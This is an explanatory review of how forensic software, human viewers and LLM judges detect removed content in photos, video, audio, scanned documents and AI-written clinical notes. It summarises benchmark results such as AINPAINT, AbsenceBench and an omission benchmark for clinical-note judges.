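Many people use AI to enlarge or sharpen photographs. This affects localizers in much the same way as full regeneration, because a model redraws the fine detail across the whole image. Mareen and colleagues found that it lowered the average F1 of three localizers on spliced edits by between 0.51 and 0.80, while ordinary resizing lowered it far less. With the same AI processing, some whole-image detectors lost most of their accuracy, others hardly changed, and one improved.

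Someone who sharpened an old photograph for a family album could therefore destroy the evidence of an earlier removal without knowing it.

#### New editing tools

Detectors also do worse on removals made with software that was not in their training. Li and colleagues trained MaskCLIP on removals by four tools and tested it on those tools and three others. Its IoU was 0.39 on the familiar tools and 0.15 on the unfamiliar ones. When they trained it on the second group instead, its IoU was 0.33 on familiar tools and 0.13 on unfamiliar ones.

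Whole-image detectors have a similar weakness. One called B-Free had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on regenerated edits of objects made with the two Stable Diffusion models, but between 0.85 and 0.88 on FLUX.1 edits. Li and colleagues also tested five whole-image detectors on edits by three commercial AI systems: ByteDance's Doubao, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. The best result was an average accuracy of 76%, and many others were 50% or lower.

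Newer editing systems have replaced several of those tested. Mareen and colleagues propose future tests on FLUX.2 and other editors that don't need the user to mark an area. Published scores therefore tend to measure how well detectors handle the previous generation of editing software.

### What newer detectors improve

DinoLizer addresses the problem of regenerated pictures. Most localizers learn two labels, "edited" and "not edited". In a regenerated picture of the warehouse, the encoder and decoder leave traces in both the new bricks and the old wall, so the traces appear under both labels. Doi and colleagues added a third label for areas that the software redrew without changing what they show. With this label, the network can learn to distinguish traces of redrawing from traces of invented content.

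The researchers tested DinoLizer on several sets of images, including pictures from SAGI, an earlier collection of about 95,000 edits, and their own collection, FOSSIL. Both collections include spliced and regenerated edits.

| Test set | DinoLizer (F1) | TruFor (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SAGI, spliced | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| SAGI, regenerated | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FOSSIL, spliced | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| FOSSIL, regenerated | 0.53 | 0.16 |

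DinoLizer's advantage is largest where TruFor is weakest. The third label explains only part of this advantage. In a separate comparison, adding the label raised DinoLizer's average F1 from 0.60 to 0.64. The rest probably comes from the underlying network and its training, which included more than 400,000 AI-processed pictures. Doi and colleagues used the competing detectors as released, without giving them the same training. The FOSSIL scores combine images where software removed an object with images where it replaced the object with a similar one, so DinoLizer's advantage on removals alone is uncertain.

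Many whole-image detectors, including those of Pandolfini and colleagues, shrink each picture to a fixed size, which can blur a small edit until it is undetectable. DinoLizer instead moves a window 504 pixels wide across a large photograph and combines the results. A key card 50 pixels wide therefore keeps its full width, enough to span three or four of the small squares that the network judges one by one. DinoLizer's F1 stayed nearly constant under strong JPEG compression but dropped noticeably when Doi and colleagues added random noise to the pictures.

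ForenScope, which Dou and colleagues developed alongside GIFTBench, combines both types of detector. One part predicts whether the picture is altered, and another marks the altered area at several levels of detail. The first part's prediction can influence the marks but can't override them, so a wrong prediction doesn't automatically erase a correct mark. After training on GIFTBench, ForenScope had an average F1 of 0.67 on nine outside collections, compared with 0.63 for SparseViT. On eight collections that also contained genuine pictures, its average AUC was 0.94. These averages include other kinds of edit as well as removals.

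The choice of training pictures made a larger difference than the new design. Dou and colleagues compared TruFor trained on older collections with TruFor trained on GIFTBench. Training on GIFTBench raised its F1 from 0.08 to 0.57 on BR-Gen, which includes many edited backgrounds, and from 0.33 to 0.92 on AutoSplice, a collection of AI edits. It lowered F1 from 0.30 to 0.16 on NIST16, an older collection of manual edits that includes removals.

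## Tests of detectors on cut video, cut audio and erased text

If a warehouse security camera records a woman for four minutes, someone who wants her out of the video can erase her from every frame or cut the four minutes out. At 25 frames a second, erasing her means inventing the wall behind her 6,000 times, with each patch consistent with the ones before and after it. Cutting the footage takes a few seconds in any video editor, and every pixel left in the file comes from the camera.

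Detectors of generated material have plenty to examine in the first case and nothing in the second. Removals from recordings and documents differ in the same way:

| Removal | New material in the file | What an examiner can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes cut from a video | None | A jump in motion, a break in the compression pattern, a gap in the clock |
| Minutes covered with earlier footage | Copied frames | Sequences that repeat |
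| A person erased from every frame | An invented patch in each frame | Traces of inpainting, leftover shadows |
| A word cut from a recording by hand | None | A break in hum, noise or echo |
| A word deleted by an AI speech editor | Usually a little speech around the join | Synthetic sound |
| A line erased from a scanned page | A patch of blank paper | Missing paper grain, broken lines, sums that no longer add up |

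### Minutes cut from a video

If a truck is crossing the yard at the moment of the cut, it will jump forward between two frames. Software can look for such jumps by estimating how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next, which is called optical flow. *A Coarse-to-fine Deep Convolutional Neural Network Framework for Frame Duplication Detection* (2018) describes earlier work that trained a classifier on optical flow to recognise deleted and inserted frames.

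A careful editor would remove the footage from before the woman arrives until after she leaves, so that the yard is empty in both shots. Hardly anything would visibly change at the cut. Even the shadows would barely shift in four minutes, because the sun moves only about one degree across the sky in that time.

A modern version of the search can miss a cut made when little is moving. Umur, Güşlü and Delibasoglu (2026), in *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams*, use a neural network to turn each frame into a list of numbers, measure the difference between neighbouring frames, and flag any difference far above the local average. Suppose the difference is usually about 0.010, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A join in the middle of some action might produce 0.030, which is 10 standard deviations above average. A join between two views of the empty yard might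 produce 0.011, which is only half a standard deviation above average and within the normal variation.

The method had a precision of 83% and correctly identified 95% of untouched videos. But the doctored videos in this test had an AI-generated segment inserted, so each had two joins between real and synthetic footage. A cut leaves only one join, between two stretches of real footage from the same camera.

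#### Compression groups

Video files save space by storing one complete frame followed by a run of frames that record only what changed, a set called a group of pictures. Suppose the warehouse camera uses groups of 12, so the complete frames are numbers 1, 13, 25 and 37. When an editor cuts the video and saves it again, the software forms new groups, but the old complete frames still leave faint traces, normally 12 frames apart. If the editor removed the five frames after frame 13, the traces would fall at 1, 13, 20 and 32, and the seven-frame interval between 13 and 20 would show where the cut was made.

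*A Survey On Video Forgery Detection* (2015) describes a method of this kind by Gironi and colleagues, and notes that it can't detect the removal of a whole group. The warehouse editor might avoid detection by accident, since four minutes is 6,000 frames, or exactly 500 groups of 12. A cut of random length has a 1 in 12 chance of being a whole number of groups.

Some trimming tools don't recompress the video, so they leave no second round of compression for an examiner to analyse. With these tools, the video after a cut usually has to resume at the start of a group of frames, because playback needs a complete frame to begin from.

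#### Clocks and copied footage

A clock in the picture makes a cut harder to hide, because the time would jump from, say, 14:10 to 14:14, much as it did in the Epstein prison video released in 2025. An editor can crop the clock out or repaint it, but repainting adds material that a detector might find. Timestamps stored in the file are weaker evidence, because editing software normally renumbers the frames when it exports a video. Software that supports Content Credentials may also log the cut as "c2pa.trimmed".

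Covering the four minutes with earlier footage of the empty yard keeps the video at its original length and adds nothing synthetic. But no camera records exactly the same noise twice, so a repeated sequence is suspicious. The 2018 network first compares long sequences to find likely copies, then examines those more closely.

#### Recent tests

Researchers have published little recent evidence on how well any of these cues work. Umur and colleagues compare ten collections of doctored video and audio, several of which include erased objects. None has a stated focus on deleted frames, though CSVTED, a 2025 collection of surveillance-style videos, covers tampering with a video's timeline more generally.

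The closest thing to a current result is in *DynaCue* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing motion between groups of videos. Its developers edited 100 clips to skip ahead by a fixed interval. Removing the tool's main measure of motion lowered its detection rate for the skips by 43 percentage points, which supports motion as a cue for missing frames. But the tool compares groups of clips, so an examiner can't use it to determine whether one particular video has a gap.

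General detectors of AI video are no substitute. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on 10,000 videos that had gone through simulated social media compression. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of real videos, none caught more than 15% of the manipulated ones. The manipulations were generated scenes, replaced people, changed lighting and extended footage, and did not include removals. Liu and colleagues also trimmed the real videos to match the length of the fakes, cropped some of them, and still labelled them real. This is sensible in a test for AI content, but it means that flagging a trimmed video counts as an error.

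As with a crop, whether a cut misleads depends on what was removed, so finding the cut isn't enough to show that it misleads. The BBC's Panorama edit of a speech by Donald Trump is an example.

### People and objects erased from moving video

Research on detecting erased objects is much further along. In *Deep Video Inpainting Detection*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues presented what they called the first learning-based study of the problem. *Trusted Video Inpainting Localization via Deep Attentive Noise Learning* (2024) later introduced TruVIL, a network that looks for differences in fine noise, much as image detectors do.

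AINPAINT is probably the largest current test set for removals. In *AINPAINT*, Montibeller, Boato and Verdoliva (2026) used nine tools to erase objects from 312 short clips, then smoothed and compressed the results in various ways to produce 25,272 edited videos. They also built a detector with the same name.

The detector that Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe in *VICA* hides parts of a video and uses a neural network to predict them from the surrounding picture and from earlier and later frames. It then compares the prediction with what the video shows. Predictions are often wrong for genuine videos too, so a second network learns which kinds of mismatch indicate editing.

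Lin and colleagues trained both detectors on removals by two of the tools and tested them on eight. The table gives the IoU for each tool.

| Removal tool | Used in training | VICA | AINPAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPN | Yes | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| STTN | Yes | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GMCNN | No | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| DSTT | No | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| FuseFormer | No | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| CoCoCo | No | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| FGVC | No | 0.60 | 0.69 |
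| LDVI | No | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Average | | 0.73 | 0.69 |

VICA's higher average comes entirely from the CoCoCo results. On the other seven tools, the AINPAINT detector is slightly ahead, at 0.75 to 0.74. An examiner who doesn't know which tool an editor used could therefore get an accurate or a poor outline from either detector.

These scores can't be compared with the much worse ones for removals from photographs, because Lin and colleagues score square patches, each 1/24 of the picture's width, and count a patch as edited if any pixel in it changed. Outlining an area in patches is easier than outlining it in pixels. Lin and colleagues also tested whole-video verdicts only on fully generated videos, so it is unclear how reliably VICA would alert someone to a removal.

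On genuine videos, VICA wrongly marked 0.39% of patches. It divides 16 frames into 4,608 patches, so a genuine clip of that length would have about 18 false marks on average. These occur mostly in featureless areas such as sky or water. Erasing a person often leaves a similar area, so a few marks on a bare wall would be weak evidence that someone had stood there.

#### Compression

Security cameras and websites compress nearly every video. Another round of compression, in either the common H.264 format or the newer HEVC, lowered VICA's average IoU from 0.73 to 0.61. The IoU of another detector, RelayFormer, fell by between 0.28 and 0.34. TruVIL scored only 0.15 even before the extra compression, though it had the same training as the others, so fine noise seems to be a poor way to detect the work of unfamiliar removal tools.

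Repeated compression can be worse. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the AUC of a leading detector of generated video fell from 0.93 to about 0.5 within five rounds. Such software may no longer help with a video that has passed through several messaging apps.

#### Shadows and reflections

Software that erases a person from a video can leave behind their shadow or reflection. *BeyondMasks* (Ekin, Sanli and colleagues, 2026) tested how thoroughly software removes objects, using 180 pairs of videos that show a scene with and without an object. Half the pairs are real scenes filmed from a tripod. Current tools often filled the object's area convincingly but failed to remove secondary effects such as shadows, reflections and ripples in water, which an examiner can spot without a detector.

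Newer tools aim to remove an object's shadows and reflections along with the object. *ROSE* (2025) describes a tool that learns from pairs of videos how an object changes the light and reflections around it. *EffectErase* (2026) reports that ROSE still struggles with shadows and reflections, and presents a tool that erases them more completely.

AINPAINT includes neither tool, so its scores don't show how well detectors work on images from software that erases both a person and her shadow. Erasing the shadow could make the edit easier or harder to detect. The software has to generate ground as well as wall, which gives a detector a larger area to find, but the shadow is also the clue that a person would be most likely to notice.

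### Words and pauses cut from a recording

Suppose someone recorded one of the men at the warehouse saying "I would sign this if the exits were clear", and an editor deleted everything after "this". To detect the cut, audio examiners look for breaks in three things that normally continue underneath speech.

- **Background noise.** Traffic or a fan has its own level and tone, and either may change suddenly at the join.
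- **Reverberation.** A word echoes briefly around a room after the speaker stops. A cut can chop off the echo of the last word kept, or leave behind the echo of a word that is no longer there.
- **Mains hum.** A recorder near a cable or a lamp often picks up a faint tone from the electricity supply.

The hum allows the most precise analysis. In Europe, the mains supply alternates about 50 times a second, so each cycle lasts about 20 milliseconds. Removing 0.73 seconds of audio takes out 36.5 cycles, which leaves the hum half a cycle out of step after the join. If the editor removes 0.74 seconds instead, the cut is exactly 37 cycles long and the hum continues without a break. When an editor ignores the hum, about one cut in ten will leave a mismatch smaller than a twentieth of a cycle.

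Longer cuts leave a second clue. The supply's frequency drifts slightly as demand rises and falls, and the drift is the same across the whole grid, so an examiner can compare the hum in a recording with a log of the grid's frequency. If the start of the recording matches the log from 14:00 to 14:10, and the rest matches it from 14:14, four minutes are missing. The comparison requires a measurable hum and enough audio on each side of the join to find a match. A review of surveillance forensics, *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (2025), also cites a method that uses mains frequency to detect doctored video.

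An editor can hide a change in noise or echo by cutting during a quiet pause and blending the two sides. A break in the mains hum is harder to hide, though a filter can remove the hum altogether. A missing hum is weak evidence of a cut because many recordings never had one.

#### Deletions by AI speech editors

AI speech editors let someone change a recording by changing its transcript. Most detectors of such edits divide a recording into short frames and label each one genuine or altered. Xue, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Speech Editing Detection and Content Localization via Prior-Enhanced Audio LLMs*, point out that this method doesn't suit deletions, because the deleted words are no longer in the file to be labelled. They therefore left deletions out of their tests of four older detectors.

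Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) scored deletions separately in *Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization*. They used recordings from two AI editors, VoiceCraft and SSR-Speech, and compared the transcripts before and after editing to tell deletions from other edits. Even where a word was deleted, the files contain altered frames that a detector can find, presumably because the editors regenerate some speech around the join. The table shows the F1 for locating altered frames with the better of two speech models.

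| Edit | VoiceCraft | SSR-Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Insertion | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Deletion | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Deletions were the hardest of the three types of edit to detect with both editors. With the two editors combined, the equal error rate was 2.1% for replacements, 3.3% for insertions and 4.8% for deletions. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses altered frames as often as it flags genuine ones. The second speech model gave the same ranking.

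The cause is uncertain. A deletion may leave less altered speech than a replacement, so each missed frame lowers the score more. If the detector misses one altered frame, F1 is 0.80 when a deletion leaves three such frames and 0.95 when a replacement leaves ten. Fursule and colleagues plan to control for this. They found that the type of edit explains only about 1% of the variation between recordings, so it is a poor predictor of whether the detector will succeed on a given recording.

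Xue and colleagues trained an audio language model to report whether someone had edited a recording, what kind of edit it was and which words it affected. Their test set had 13,206 deletions, 27,394 other edits and 5,370 genuine recordings. The model's equal error rate was 10.1% without the deletions and 8.4% with them.

The paper gives no score for deletions alone, but its accuracy figures allow an estimate. The model judged 96.0% of recordings correctly when the test set excluded deletions and 95.2% when it included them. If its other answers were the same in both tests, it recognised about 93% of the deletions. So a detector can often tell that an AI editor has removed a word, even though it can't mark the missing word.

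The model also guesses the missing words from context, and a fluent guess could mislead an investigator. The test excludes cuts like the one in the warehouse example, because Xue and colleagues allowed no deletions at the start or end of a sentence. "I would sign this" is a complete sentence, and nothing in it suggests that a condition followed.

Neither study tested a plain cut made by hand. Both measure how well a detector recognises the output of AI editors, so their scores could greatly overstate how well it would catch a cut made with an ordinary audio program. AI edits may also become more like plain cuts. *dots.tts.edit* (2026) describes an editor that treats a deletion as a replacement of zero length and reuses the original samples of the speech it keeps. It can still adjust the sounds next to the join, but regenerating less audio leaves less for a detector to find.

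### Lines erased from scanned documents

Suppose the woman also wrote her warning about the fire exit on an inspection form, and the manager has a scan of it. He can copy a blank patch of the page over the warning, paint over it in white or have an AI tool fill the space. All three methods put something new where the writing was, just as erasing an object from a photograph does, but blank paper is much easier to imitate than a brick wall.

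In a detailed colour scan, an examiner can still look for a painted patch that lacks the paper's faint grain and any writing showing through from the back. The patch may also interrupt a printed line on the form. JPEG compression leaves pale grey halos around letters, and these can survive if the manager erased too close to the ink.

Many office scanners remove these clues by turning the paper pure white. Every background pixel then has the maximum brightness of 255, as does every pixel of a white patch. The patch is identical to the page around it, so the erasure, like a clean cut in a recording, leaves no synthetic material to detect.

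Tests of document detectors mostly concern changed text. *RiSE* (2026) and *ForensicHub* (2025) describe the main collections:

| Collection | Images used in RiSE | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| DocTamper | 152,000 | Copying, pasting and printing text on contracts, receipts and books |
| T-SROIE | 1,579 | AI-altered text on scanned receipts |
| OSTF | 3,046 | Text in photographs, altered by eight AI tools |
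| Tampered-IC13 | 589 | AI-altered text in photographs |
| RTM | 3,444 | Copying, pasting, printing and erasing text on forms and other documents |

RTM is the only one of these datasets whose description includes erasure as a category. DocTamper's copying edits may include a few erasures, since an editor could erase a word by copying blank paper over it. There seem to be no published scores for erasures alone, and overall scores on RTM combine them with three other kinds of edit. It is therefore an open question whether document detectors find erased text less often than altered text, though the results for photographs suggest that they would.

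DocTamper's size is also misleading. *Efficient Document Tampering Localization with Multi-Level Discrepancy Features and Unified DCT-Quantization Embedding* (2026) explains that DocTamper's automated editing leaves traces, which detectors can learn instead of general signs of tampering. RTM includes edits made by people, which are closer to real fraud, but it has far fewer images. DocTamper also has no untouched pages, according to *ForensicHub*, so researchers can't use it to measure how often a detector flags genuine documents as tampered.

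A document's content can reveal an erasure that its pixels don't show. Suppose a receipt lists items at $12.50, $8.00 and $30.00, with a total of $50.50. If someone erases the $8.00 line, the remaining items add up to only $42.50. The editor then has to change the total as well, and document detectors have trained on altered digits. The inspection form has no total to check, so an empty comment box looks the same whether the manager erased the warning or nobody ever wrote one.

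## Experiments on whether people and AI reviewers notice omissions

Forensic software has nothing to examine when information was never recorded, but a reader might notice that something is missing, such as any mention of fire exits in an inspection report. In one experiment, people who had to choose which of two photographs had something erased were usually right. In another, where half of the photographs were genuine, people missed most of the edits that an AI model had rated as convincing. AI reviewers have been much better at judging what a document contains than at noticing what it lacks. They improve when they check a list of facts one at a time, but still miss most omissions.

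### People looking at edited photographs

The largest experiment on erased objects ran on Deep Angel, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched in August 2018. Its software could erase, for example, all the people or dogs from a photograph and fill the gaps. In *Human detection of machine manipulated media*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2019) showed visitors two photographs at a time and asked which one had something removed, so a random guess would be right half the time.

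Visitors gave 242,216 answers from 16,542 internet addresses, and 86% were correct. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. If visitors guessed at random whenever they didn't see the edit, they saw it 72% of the time and guessed correctly in half of the remaining 28%.

The site revealed the answer after each guess, and visitors improved with practice. Among those who made at least ten guesses, 78% were right on the first pair and 88% on the tenth. Ten pairs took them a little over a minute. On edits that an outside rater considered high quality, accuracy rose from 75% to 83%. Visitors also learned to spot erased people faster than other erased things. Groh and colleagues suspect that a missing person leaves a feeling of absence that a missing football or phone does not.

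These scores probably overstate how often a newspaper reader would notice that someone had erased the woman from the warehouse photograph. Visitors to Deep Angel knew that one of the two pictures had something missing. The unedited picture also showed a different scene and came from a standard research collection, while visitors had submitted the edited ones, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to tell the two sources apart. The software was also crude by today's standards and produced convincing results only when the object was small and the background was natural and uncluttered.

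People did worse in a more recent test by Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues, in *SAGI*, the collection of about 95,000 AI edits on which DinoLizer was tested. Forty-two people judged 1,000 photographs, half of them edited. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had already sorted the edited pictures into two groups. It rejected any that looked unrealistic, then compared each remaining one with its original twice, swapping the order the second time. A picture went into the "deceiving" group if GPT-4o preferred it to the original in either comparison or called both a tie.

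Participants recognised 74% of the less convincing edits, 35% of the deceiving ones, and 55% of all 500 edited pictures. The first two figures come from different sets of 250 pictures, although Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe the difference as a drop.

A person answering at random would recognise about half of the edited pictures. The 35% score doesn't necessarily mean that people did worse than chance, though, because a cautious viewer who calls most pictures genuine will miss many edits but rarely mislabel a genuine one. To tell whether participants were cautious or bad at spotting edits, one would also need the share of genuine pictures that they called edited. Their marks on the pictures are less ambiguous, since the average IoU between the marked and edited areas was only 0.13 on the deceiving edits.

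The test mixed replaced and removed objects and did not score removals separately. But someone erasing a witness could use the same sorting method, by making several versions and keeping one that an AI model can't distinguish from the original.

The best-known comparison of additions and removals is *CT-GAN* (2019), in which Mirsky and colleagues used AI to add tumours to some CT scans of lungs and remove them from others, then asked three radiologists to diagnose the patients. The radiologists found cancer in about 99% of the scans with an added tumour and declared the patient healthy in about 94% of those with a tumour removed. When warned about the tampering, they still misdiagnosed about 60% of the additions and 87% of the removals in another set of scans.

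The warning therefore helped much more with additions than with removals, perhaps because a removed tumour leaves only ordinary-looking tissue. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only three readers and the second set was small.

### Deleted lines when both versions are available

Comparing two versions of a text should be easier than judging a single picture. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave language models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. A model that repeated the whole original would find every missing line, but only about a tenth of its answer would be correct, giving an F1 score of about 18%.

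The best of the 14 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%. It scored 95% on numbers and 87% on poems, but only 31% on code, where no model scored above 40%.

Fu and colleagues also gave three of the models texts with extra lines inserted at the same rate:

| Model | Poems (F1) | Code (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lines deleted | 74% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, lines deleted | 30% | 31% |
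| Llama 4 Maverick, lines deleted | 33% | 29% |
| All three models, lines inserted | About 99% | At least 86% |

The inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, so they would have stood out in a poem and even more in a computer program. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how odd the insertions were. Inserting lines from other poems would have been a fairer comparison. All these models are also long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

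Fu and colleagues' proposed explanation is more likely to apply to newer models, because it concerns attention, a mechanism that most language models share. When a model processes a word, it computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" for each word in the input. The words whose keys match best have the most influence on what the model does next. The model can attend to an inserted line because its words have keys, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the copy for the model to attend to.

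To test this idea, the researchers put a placeholder in the copy wherever a line was missing. Scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a placeholder also shows where to look, which would help any reader. The deleted line also still has keys in the original, so a model could search the copy for each original line in turn. Models that reason before answering may do something similar. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% and added about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), nearly three times the length of the average document.

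GPT-4.1-mini tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. This is discouraging because someone hiding evidence would usually delete one line rather than a tenth of the document.

However, nobody needs a language model for this task. An ordinary text-comparison program, such as "diff", lists every missing line exactly and almost instantly. An auditor with two copies of the warehouse's door log should run one. The program doesn't help check the manager's report against a recording of the inspection, because nearly every sentence will differ even if the report is honest and complete.

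### Missing entries in a list

Reviewers often have only one version of a document and must work out what it should contain. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on lists of words that fit a given meaning. The researchers either added two wrong words to a list or deleted two right ones, then asked the reviewer what to remove and what to add. They also gave GPT-5.1 lists based on a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and showed it all 15 candidate words.

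| Reviewer | Type of list | Wrong words caught | Missing words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Meaning | 71% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Meaning | 86% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Meaning | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-5.1 | Meaning | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | Rule | 94% | 64% |

The larger models found more missing words partly because they suggested more words overall. Qwen2.5-72B proposed an average of 5.5 additions to lists that were already correct. GPT-5.1 suggested additions to 84% of the correct lists based on meaning and 54% of those based on a rule.

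Chen and colleagues therefore subtract these false alarms. On the lists with a rule, GPT-5.1's score for missing words falls from 64% to 9%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its score for wrong words falls from 94% to 30%. The subtraction is harsh because any unneeded suggestion counts as a false alarm, but the reviewer gets credit only for naming the exact word. GPT-5.1 is probably better at finding missing words than 9% suggests, but a user would struggle to pick out its good suggestions from the rest.

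Some of this difficulty would affect any reviewer, including a person. A reviewer can find a wrong word by checking each word on the list, but to be sure that nothing is missing, they must consider every word that is not on the list or know how many there should be. A signed count of a log's entries is useful because it shows how many entries there should be.

Reviewing a document repeatedly may not make it more complete. Suppose a manager's report leaves out a woman's warning about the fire exit, and three reviewers in turn strike out whatever they find wrong. Each round makes the report more accurate, but the warning is still missing at the end.

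A model does better when it can apply a clear rule to one candidate at a time. Chen and colleagues had models write the lists themselves, choosing from the 15 words. Switching on reasoning raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.98 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.88 to 0.96 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Reasoning helped less reliably when the models had to write tests for computer programs, a task with no simple rule to apply. Opus 4.8 improved from 0.65 to 0.86, but GPT-5.1 did not.

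### Clinical notes with facts removed

Checking a summary against its source is closer to what most AI reviewers do. Some doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note but sometimes leave out important facts. The usual automated check is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the transcript and the note and looks for errors.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing whether LLM judges notice omissions. The study comes from Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. The benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a complete note and a version with one flaw. The flaw is a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. Five pairs were not used in the main tests.

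Removing a fact completely from a clinical note was hard, because about a third of the facts in the complete notes appeared in more than one place. A panel of AI models rejected 44% of the attempts at complete removal, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or because the note no longer read naturally.

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a simple judge. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked for important omissions. The versions also differed in whether they answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and in whether they gave one answer or combined eight. The table shows three of these versions and a judge based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each figure is the probability that the judge rates the flawed note below its complete version, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance.

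| Judge | Added or altered facts | Removed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Checks support, yes or no, one answer | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Checks support and completeness, yes or no, one answer | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Checks support and completeness, score, eight answers | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, checks support and completeness, score, one answer | 0.96 | 0.68 |

All eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts and between 0.50 and 0.63 on removed ones.

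Even these figures overstate how well the judges would do in a hospital, where there is no complete version for comparison. When each judge saw a single note and decided whether to flag it, the version that gave eight scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes. The yes-or-no judges that checked completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. Asking about missing facts led the judges to flag more notes of both kinds, but didn't make them much better at telling which notes had an omission.

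This weakness depends partly on the model. The Gemini judge flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and 2% of the complete ones, so its detection rate was low but clearly better than chance. On a smaller set of notes, time to reason raised the score of one of the simple judges on removed facts from 0.57 to 0.67. It also made every judge tested better at spotting added or altered facts, so the gap between the two kinds of error remained.

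#### Checking one fact at a time

"Is anything missing?" is a hard question because it doesn't say what to look for. "Does the note mention the patient's allergy to clindamycin?" is much easier. Fox and colleagues built a checker that turns the hard question into many easy ones:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes facts that are unsupported, trivial or repeated, and grades the rest by importance.
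3. The judge looks for each remaining fact in the note and records whether it is there.
4. The checker flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

In the warehouse case, the first model would work from a transcript of the inspection. Its list should include "she warned that a fire exit was blocked", and the judge would then search the manager's report for that warning.

The checker flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes. It flagged 40% of the notes missing a critical fact. It therefore missed most omissions, but the best of the other single-prompt judges from the same model family caught only about a third as many at a similar false alarm rate.

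Most of the improvement comes from the separate answers in step 3. When Fox and colleagues gave a simple judge a list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result on removed facts rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. When the judge answered separately for each fact, its result was 0.79.

The rule about critical facts in step 4 also affects how many omissions the checker catches. The checker could instead use the share of facts that the note covers, but one missing fact out of 38 hardly changes that share, which averaged 95% for complete notes and 93% for notes with an omission. On a smaller set of notes, a threshold on this share caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms.

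Step 2 is there because summaries are meant to leave things out. A cruder checker listed about 62 facts without grading them and flagged any note that didn't cover them all. It flagged 98.7% of the complete notes.

Fox and colleagues also used a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the ones that score best. With the resulting prompt, the judge lists the facts and checks each one in a single answer. Given enough room to reason, this judge flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. It costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the four-step checker. However, it gives only a score, while the checker identifies the missing fact.

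The four-step checker is worse at catching added or altered facts. It scored only 0.66 on them, compared with 0.94 for the best simple judge, because an invented fact doesn't remove any of the listed facts. Anyone using it would need a second judge for false statements. The single prompt avoids this problem, scoring 0.98.

A physician reviewed ten notes on which the four-step checker and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which system had given which answer, and agreed with the checker on all ten. However, the physician was one of the researchers, and ten disagreements can't establish how accurate the checker is overall.

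#### What a flag is worth

The value of a flag depends on how many notes are flawed. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes and 100 of them lack an important fact. The four-step checker would flag about 25 of the flawed notes and miss 75. It would also flag 2.7% of the 900 complete notes, or about 24.

| Judge | Correct flags | False flags | Flawed notes missed | Chance that a flag is correct | Chance that an unflagged note is flawed |
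|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, eight scores | 8 | 59 | 92 | 12% | 9.8% |
| Four-step checker | 25 | 24 | 75 | 50% | 7.9% |
| Single prompt | 37 | 56 | 63 | 40% | 7.0% |

Half of the four-step checker's flags would be correct, so a doctor who reread the 49 flagged notes would not be wasting much time. But the lack of a flag only slightly lowers the chance that a note is flawed, from 10% before the check to 7.9%.

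If 300 of the 1,000 notes were flawed, about 80% of the checker's flags would be correct, but if only 10 were flawed, that share would fall to about 8%.

The rates also change on notes from real products. Fox and colleagues ran the judges on 261 notes by commercial AI scribes. An earlier review had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no errors in the other 174. The four-step checker flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. At the checker's new rates, the clinic would get about 52 correct flags and 202 false ones.

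Some of those false flags may be correct, because the earlier review could have missed omissions. The checker also found more facts missing from real notes (an average of 2.0 per note) than from benchmark notes (1.1), so a clinic would need to set its threshold using its own notes. With the threshold adjusted this way, the single prompt flagged 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5% of the others.

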